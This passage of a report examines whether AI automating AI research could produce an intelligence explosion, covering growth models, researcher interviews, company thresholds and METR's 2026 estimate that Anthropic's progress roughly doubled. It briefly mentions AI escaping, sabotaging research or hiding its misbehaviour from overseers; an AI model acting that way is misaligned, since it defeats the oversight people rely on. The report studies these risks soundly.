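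In the second, they counted how many experiments the size of its largest training run each company could afford. Those runs grew so fast that the cost of one such experiment rose relative to wages, even though each operation became cheaper. Companies still spent a shrinking share of their budgets on staff and a growing share on experiments, which suggests that they could not do without the experiments. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

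A software explosion requires r above 1 if compute and research labor are substitutes. If they are complements, Whitfill and Wu show that software can explode only if human researchers alone would already have caused an explosion, which they find fairly implausible.

The data are too weak to choose between the two versions. Whitfill and Wu relied on one report of how OpenAI divided its computing power in 2024, and assumed that every company in every year used a third as much for research as for training. The second version therefore holds constant the number of large experiments a company could run, which is one of the two quantities it is meant to study. A later estimate for the same company and year is very different, with about 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing going to experiments and only 10 percent to final training runs. The first version is also uncertain,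 because its elasticity fell to 0.89, slightly below the dividing line, when Whitfill and Wu changed how they priced computing power.

Even if researchers and computing power are complements, the exact elasticity of substitution between them matters a great deal. Suppose a company spends equally on researchers and on computing power for experiments, and then gets unlimited free AI researchers. In Whitfill and Wu's model, its total research effort can rise by at most 8 percent if the elasticity is 0.1, double if it is 0.5, and grow about 300-fold if it is 0.89, before the shortage of computing power stops it. A safety team would have trouble distinguishing a 300-fold increase from an explosion, even though it isn't one in the mathematical sense because it has a limit.

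Data could run short as well. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. AI research may partly avoid this problem, as mathematics and coding do, because an agent can change a model, measure the result and learn from it. Such feedback is slower and more expensive in biology.

### Tasks that remain hard to automate

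Many of these models treat better software as more copies of the same researcher. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that many weak researchers may never achieve what one excellent researcher can. In its model, research consists of complementary tasks, and AI progress has two separate effects. It lets the same chips do more AI work, and it reduces the share of tasks that only people can do. More copies increase the amount of AI work but don't reduce that share, so a company with millions of AI researchers could still have to wait for its human staff to finish their tasks.

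Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe a related possibility, a temporary "growth spurt". Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and AI learns to improve only one of them. Even if that process becomes free, training costs only halve. Progress would be very fast for a while and then stop until AI could improve the other process too. Cunningham and colleagues expect the fastest gains in work where a computer can easily check the result, such as making a model run faster, and slower gains in designing new kinds of model. They also think AI could become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at most other work.

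They then asked whether AI is already speeding up research enough for progress to keep accelerating without more staff or chips. This does not require full automation. The answer depends on the product of three quantities:

- The return to research. Software efficiency had been tripling every year, and so had research effort, which gives a return of 1.
- The effect of software on ability. Here they used Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number. If software becomes about 2.7 times as efficient, a model gains roughly 6.5 points.
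- The effect of ability on research. This is the increase in research effort from a model that scores one point higher, which nobody has measured directly.

The product must exceed 1, so each extra point must raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model Anthropic released in February 2025 with its first coding agent. Anthropic's engineers later reported that AI made them four times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think this is very likely an overestimate, but even a fourfold gain spread over 16 points is only 9 percent per point.

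They concluded that progress was not yet sustaining itself, though the effect was probably getting stronger. That conclusion is fragile. They also cited an estimate that all software improvements together increase efficiency tenfold a year, rather than threefold. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the requirement falls from 15 percent to about 7 percent, so 9 percent would be enough. But research effort may have grown faster than they assumed, which would raise the requirement again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

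Feedback from the rest of the economy could make growth explosive even if software progress alone fell short. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research sectors in which discoveries in one, such as chips, make researchers in others more productive. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth explodes if these effects together outweigh diminishing returns. In one simulation, AI does all software research and only 5 percent of the work in other sectors, and the model reaches a singularity within six years. Davidson and colleagues found that bottlenecks did not prevent this if AI took over the remaining tasks quickly enough. The argument depends heavily on that condition, and Chan and colleagues say there are no good data on which tasks will be hardest to automate.

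### How long each generation takes

The longest fixed delay in AI research is probably the training run, which can last three months or more. Eth and Davidson answered that a company could use part of each efficiency gain to finish sooner. If software becomes 30 times as efficient, the company can cut a 60-day run to 20 days and still train the model with ten times the effective compute. If every run took a third as long as the one before (60 days, then 20, then about 7), infinitely many runs would fit into 90 days.

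The usual growth equations treat improvement as continuous, as if each small gain in ability immediately helped to produce the next. The takeoff forecast for *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI improves itself to superintelligence by 2027, uses such equations. Ord examined the assumption of continuous improvement in August 2026. Real AI systems improve in steps, and he calls the time each step takes the generation time. He proved that ability can become infinite by a fixed date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero fast enough. If there is a minimum generation time, only a finite number of generations can occur before that date, and their finite gains cannot add up to infinity, however large each one is.

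Ord thinks generation times are very unlikely to get arbitrarily close to zero. He expects growth to speed up while AI replaces people and shortens each generation, continue at a high but steady rate once generations cannot get shorter, and then level off near some limit. In that case, r above 1 would not lead to a true singularity.

This is a strong argument against taking the infinities literally, but it offers a safety team little reassurance. Even if each generation took at least 20 days, a company could produce 18 in a year. If each was 1.5 times as capable as the last, the total gain would be almost 1,500-fold.

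Ord also shows that a limited period of growth can't show whether a process is heading for a singularity. If an AI's ability grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third, this growth would look like an explosion in the standard model, but ability would never become infinite if the pattern continued. Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times.

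### Researchers who doubt it

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 people from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025. Twenty named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but 16 of the interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Only two people clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

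Interviewees mentioned computing power most often as a constraint, in 11 interviews, while five people mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected ideas to be harder for AI. One doctoral student argued that most research ideas are mediocre and a few are extremely valuable, but that even experts with decades of experience struggle to pick those few in advance. A model trained on past research tends to learn what is typical, so it may be worst at finding the exceptions. Two others thought AI could easily produce ideas and the hard part would be rejecting the bad ones.

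This objection is better than a general appeal to diminishing returns because it identifies work that extra copies of an AI might not help with. The growth models assume that AI can already do that work, so they can't be used to rebut it. METR later found that its staff saw no use in any of the tests of AI that AI models had designed, which supports the doubters. But AI models can now finish far longer tasks than they could at the time of the interviews.

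People at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles. Each side had an explanation for the other's opinion. Company researchers said they had watched one confident objection after another fail. Academics said their profession had seen decades of broken promises about AI, and one participant said that anyone who raised an intelligence explosion at a university risked looking like a crackpot. Sceptics pointed out that companies have investors to impress. These explanations give reasons to discount both sides' confidence, but they do not show who is right. The sample cannot settle the question either, because Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found many of the 25 who took part through personal contacts or papers on self-improving AI.

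### Whether a threshold needs an explosion

Google DeepMind's higher research level mentions hyperbolic growth, which in the standard model requires r above 1. Anthropic's doubled pace and OpenAI's fivefold pace do not depend on r, because a company could reach either without an explosion if AI gave it a large one-time increase in research labour.

Eth and Davidson thought even their case with r at 0.7 was worrying. Software would improve about thirtyfold in ten months, perhaps as much as AI systems now improve in a year from software and hardware together, and AI could already do all the work of AI researchers by then. Progress would continue even if a company stopped buying chips at that point in the hope of pausing it.

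They suggested that companies commit not to let AI speed up software progress across the field beyond some limit, such as five times the recent pace, without special precautions. These could include security against theft by governments or escape by the AI, monitoring for sabotage, and outside approval of major decisions. OpenAI published its own fivefold threshold three weeks later. Davidson had been drafting a paper since 2024 on how companies' policies could deal with AI that accelerates AI progress, so OpenAI's staff might have heard the idea earlier. But OpenAI counts generations of its own models instead of measuring software progress across the field, and the only evidence of a link is that both used the same number at about the same time.

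A threshold based on annual progress can also miss a temporary speed-up, even one that lasts long enough to outpace a company's tests. With r at 0.7, software would improve about 45-fold over a full year. If training compute also grew by its usual factor of 4.2, the total gain would be roughly 200-fold, well short of the 1,000-fold gain that Anthropic used to illustrate two years of progress in one. But in the first month, software would double six times as fast as it did in 2025.

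One company researcher in the interviews made the opposite complaint, that AI might reach a threshold such as automated research without much happening, and a ban would then have held back useful work for nothing. Faster research could also produce better safety methods. Both are good arguments against an automatic halt for every modest speed-up, but weaker ones against extra testing and security, which are less burdensome and which a company can relax later.

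Another participant explained that any such line is hard to draw because "the more concrete your red line, the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger itself. A threshold that required r above 1 would have the opposite problem: it would describe the feared outcome exactly, but nobody could apply it. Estimates of r range from well below 1 to above 3, and observing a few months of rapid growth would not narrow them enough. The pace of progress and the share of research that AI does are cruder measures, but a company can at least try to observe them.

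The value of r matters more for how early the safeguards have to be ready. If r is 0.7, progress slows on its own, and an unprepared company has some chance to catch up. If r is 3, the first five doublings take 73 days, less than the three months that Anthropic's first policy allowed between rounds of tests.

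## 2026: companies and evaluators measure the acceleration itself

By early 2026, Anthropic's models could do the day-long programming tasks that the company had once used to show that a model was too weak to speed up research. Whether Anthropic had reached its threshold now depended on how fast the whole company was progressing, which no test of a single model could measure. During the year, Anthropic and METR both tried to measure that pace with data from inside the company.

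### A doubled pace, with a cause

Anthropic's 2024 threshold already included a doubled pace. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the version that took effect in July 2026, which differs in several ways:

| | October 2024 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Required pace | Two years of progress in one | Twice the normal rate |
| Normal rate | Average from early 2018 to early 2024 | Fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research |
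| Measure | Effective compute of the world's most capable model | Overall progress in capabilities |
| Cause | Any | Plausibly AI automating AI research, rather than faster growth in computing power or other inputs |
| Evidence | Observed or projected | Observed or expected |

A company could have met the 2024 test with one enormous training run and no help from AI. The condition about the cause rules this out, but it also makes the threshold harder to apply, because someone now has to estimate what the pace would have been without AI.

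Comparing progress with the fastest past rate, instead of an average, makes the threshold harder to meet if past progress was uneven. The company also has to decide when AI began to contribute "much". If staff were already getting substantial help from AI in 2025, a baseline that includes 2025 is too high, and the acceleration will look smaller than it is.

Anthropic's first risk report of 2026 had concentrated on full automation. In February the company argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research in any field, relying partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and thought the survey provided little evidence because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the argument left out the possibility that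 AI could speed up research substantially before it could do all of it.

METR still agreed that the risk was very low. By then it had other evidence, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated an important field. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied on the February report alone.

### What a company could track

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, had proposed a wider set of measurements in March. They argued that benchmarks mostly cover software engineering, and that a good score does not reveal how much a company's work has changed. They proposed 14 metrics, including these:

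| What to track | What it could reveal | A weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power needed to reach a fixed score | How fast software is improving | Cannot separate better methods from better data or larger training runs |
| Staff estimates of how much AI helps | Which kinds of work are speeding up | People misjudge their own productivity |
| How researchers spend their hours | A shift from doing the work to checking it | Misses mental effort and time away from the screen |
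| AI's part in major decisions, such as starting a training run | How much authority people have handed over | Staff may have reasons to understate it |
| Defects in work done by AI | Whether human review is keeping up | Reviewers may disagree about what counts as a defect |
| Number of researchers | Whether AI is replacing them | AI may first make researchers more valuable, so hiring could rise |

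Several of these metrics concern what Chan and colleagues call the oversight gap, the difference between how much checking the research needs and how much it gets. AI can widen the gap by producing more work than people can review. It can also narrow the gap, because AI systems leave detailed logs and can be monitored constantly, which people would not accept for their own work. If a company's research doubled in speed and its checking more than kept up, the company might be safer than before, but a measurement of pace alone would not show this.

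Chan and colleagues also wanted companies to compare safety research with other research. Safety research may be harder to speed up because safety is harder to measure, especially if AI systems hide their misbehaviour. Some of the figures are commercially sensitive, so the researchers suggested that governments collect them in confidence and perhaps publish only industry totals.

### What Anthropic reported

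In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* published a good deal of internal data. Jack Clark co-wrote it, and Holden Karnofsky and others gave feedback. As of May, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic merged, up from a few percent before the company launched its coding agent in February 2025.

Anthropic says the eightfold rise in code per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. Kwa based an estimate of researchers' output on that figure, assuming the code was as good as before. Many Anthropic staff thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly equal to it by mid-2026, though not everyone agreed.

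Even a real eightfold gain in coding would not make research eight times as fast. If coding is half the job and becomes eight times as fast, the whole job gets only about 1.8 times as fast. Anthropic had already run into this problem, since its staff could not review code as quickly as Claude wrote it.

Anthropic also asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would have without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. The company thought the true figure was somewhat lower and cited METR's finding that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

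Anthropic's most dramatic figure comes from a test it repeats with each new model. Claude gets a program that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The gain depends on how inefficient the original program was, so the result does not mean that Anthropic can train its real models 52 times as fast. The improvement since 2025 is still good evidence that Claude had become much better at a task with a fixed goal and an automatic score.

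Anthropic also gave agents an open problem in AI safety: whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent, using 800 combined hours of work and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not carry over cleanly to full-sized models.

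Judgement is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked it to suggest the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, then compared the suggestion with what the researcher had done. Mythos Preview's suggestion won 64 percent of the time, up from 51 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 five months earlier.

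The comparison favours Claude, because Anthropic chose moments when the human could have done better. When it repeated the test on 127 moments when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models won only about 20 percent of the time. The rise from 51 to 64 percent is therefore stronger evidence that Claude's judgement is improving than that it is now better than people's. A Claude model also graded the results, as it did for Anthropic's finding that Claude succeeded at 76 percent of the most open-ended coding tasks in May.

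Anthropic answered doubts about judgement by arguing that most AI progress is incremental. Researchers make something larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again, and Claude is good at this. If people only have to set the direction, which is a small share of the work, each of them can direct much more research. This is a reasonable argument for faster progress, but it doesn't show that the acceleration will continue, because the people who choose directions and check results could become the next bottleneck.

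### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

To measure the pace directly, a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR's own account, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), also lists measurements from different stages of training, internal analyses of how much AI speeds up the work, and forecasts for a future model.

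METR saw much more than outsiders usually do, but it did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. METR was unsure how far the result applied to less tidy work. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but did not mention the restriction to well-specified tasks.

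The public part of the estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score. It divides the index's rate of increase after a chosen date by the rate before it. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, one year produces nearly two years of progress at the earlier pace, similar to the 2024 test of two years' progress in one.

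The choice of date can greatly affect the measured acceleration, because a trend line through only a few recent models can be very steep. In April, Anthropic had made a similar calculation for Mythos Preview. With Claude Opus 4.5 as the dividing point, the index went from rising 15.5 points a year to rising 28.8, or 1.86 times as fast. With Claude Opus 4.6, released less than three months later, it rose about 4.3 times as fast after the dividing point as before.

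METR's later estimate used more models, including some that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz notes that the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and argues that the public models alone could still be read as showing steady progress with a single jump at Mythos. Other reasonable choices in METR's analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Models are also approaching the maximum scores on the benchmarks, which makes further gains harder to detect.

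When METR included models from all developers, the acceleration fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might be too low, or that other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Anthropic's 2024 threshold concerned the world's most capable model rather than Anthropic's own progress, so by that standard the evidence for a doubling would be weaker.

### How much of the gain came from AI

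METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80 percent, but called that figure substantially uncertain. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own, although researchers described "signs of life".

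If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80 percent of the increase, AI's contribution alone would make progress about 1.8 times as fast. That would meet Anthropic's threshold if AI only has to be the main reason for a doubled pace, but would fall slightly short if AI has to double the pace by itself.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, objects that METR gave AI too much credit. Training compute is only part of what a company uses, and researchers also need computing power for experiments. If AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong reason to buy more of it so that they can test their extra ideas. Tadepalli uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

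pace of software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

To double the pace on its own, AI would have to raise effective labour about 3.5-fold. If the company expanded research compute in proportion to labour, each would only have to double, and labour would account for 55 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale. AI's share would then be 55 percent of METR's 80 percent, or about 44 percent, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that it is below half.

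The same formula gives a rough check on the staff survey. Quadrupling labour without adding research compute would make progress about 2.1 times as fast, and doubling labour would make it 1.5 times as fast. The survey and the benchmark trend are therefore compatible, although the exponents are assumptions and the respondents may have overestimated their gains.

Tadepalli's objection is a good argument against treating 80 percent as AI's direct contribution. But if Anthropic bought the extra computing power because AI had made it worth buying, AI is still an indirect cause of what that computing power achieved. The July threshold excludes acceleration that comes from computing power, but Cotra's summary leaves unclear whether the exclusion still applies when AI is the reason for the extra computing power. The answer also affects policy, since Tadepalli thinks the result favours regulations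 that limit computing power for research, which would slow progress even if AI kept making researchers more productive.

### The missing evidence

Readers cannot check most of this. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the details were confidential and might help its competitors move faster. Their agreement allowed METR to reveal that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the hidden material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

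The company's reason is plausible, because describing what works would help competitors and might speed up the whole field. But METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's interpretation as well as its honesty.

Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, had argued against that kind of reliance six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Cotra accepted that outsiders would have to trust evaluators not to lie, but argued that they should not have to trust evaluators' judgement on difficult scientific questions and should be able to read the evidence and form their own views. Publishing the evidence would also show which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly to the companies. Cotra expected some redactions, but the November assessment fell far short of this ideal.

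### How close Anthropic was to its threshold

Anthropic had given the public a more reassuring answer in August. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that the company thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR also saw a private version of that month's risk report, which Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) compares with the public one. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of 2. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but said it might plausibly have passed a factor of 2 overall.

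METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That seems right, because none of these measurements can distinguish 1.97 from 2. The public wording was defensible as a central estimate, but it hid how close the company was to the threshold. Anthropic's 2025 policy had required the acceleration to be sufficiently far below the threshold, and 1.97 would hardly have qualified.

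METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on the same day as the November assessment. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought those models might plausibly have already crossed the early warning threshold. The two judgements are consistent because an early warning is meant to come before the danger.

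The same week, Anthropic wrote in its share offering filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. After reading METR's public assessment and the policy, Cotra thought Anthropic had already met it.

Under the July policy, Anthropic can meet the threshold on expected progress as well as observed progress. This rule is sensible for safety, because a company can't confirm a year of doubled progress until the year is over. But outsiders are even less able to check a forecast about unreleased models than a benchmark trend.

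### Whether METR is independent enough

The public relies on METR, so its independence matters. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued that it is not, because METR is too small, its staff are too close to Anthropic's, and Anthropic can take away any power METR has over it. Gyges was writing in September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thought METR would probably fail the standard for accountants, who would normally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they audited.

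In October, Anthropic wrote in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that an evaluator should not hold shares in a company it assesses or depend on it financially. METR largely meets that standard. It is funded by donations and took no payment for the November assessment, though Anthropic provided free use of its models. METR's policy is to avoid conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest. It disclosed that one member of the assessment team had discussed a job at Anthropic and turned down an offer, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed their work.

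Disclosure answers the charge of hidden bias well, but it gives METR no power. During the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between safety and improving capabilities. METR could report this but could not insist on the check. METR also acknowledged that it might lose future access if it criticised redactions. Its disclosure rules therefore do not refute Gyges's argument about authority, while the argument about personal closeness is harder to assess.

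METR's record is some evidence against simple favouritism. It called the evidence in Anthropic's February report inadequate and challenged the company's public account in August. But closeness could also lead METR to share Anthropic's expectations of rapid progress, and a company selling shares may welcome an outside finding that its research has doubled in speed. According to Mowshowitz, though, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration. None of this can replace a second evaluator with the same data and fewer personal ties to the company.

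### What a doubled pace leaves open

Lorica wonders what should count as AI-driven self-improvement. At Anthropic, people still chose the problems, decided which results to trust and paid for the computing power. METR did not find that AI was improving itself without human involvement. "Self-improvement" is a misleading name for this if it suggests a machine rewriting itself, as Yudkowsky once imagined. But a company and its models can form a feedback loop even if neither could sustain it alone. The July threshold requires only that AI plausibly be responsible for the faster pace.

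It is harder to predict whether the loop will strengthen. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, and Cotra calculated that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Toner and colleagues had warned that new data might not settle such disputes, because people with different assumptions about AI research can each explain the same results.

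For example, someone who expects an intelligence explosion can see the doubled pace as the beginning of one, while someone who expects bottlenecks can see it as a one-time gain from automating code, which will fade once human judgement or computing power for experiments runs short. Both could have predicted roughly the same figure for 2026, which is compatible with values of r, the returns to research effort, above or below 1.

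Better evidence would show whether each improvement in AI is still producing as much extra research as the last, and which parts of the work are slowing down the rest. METR saw some evidence on both questions, but its estimates of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks are among the material Anthropic redacted.
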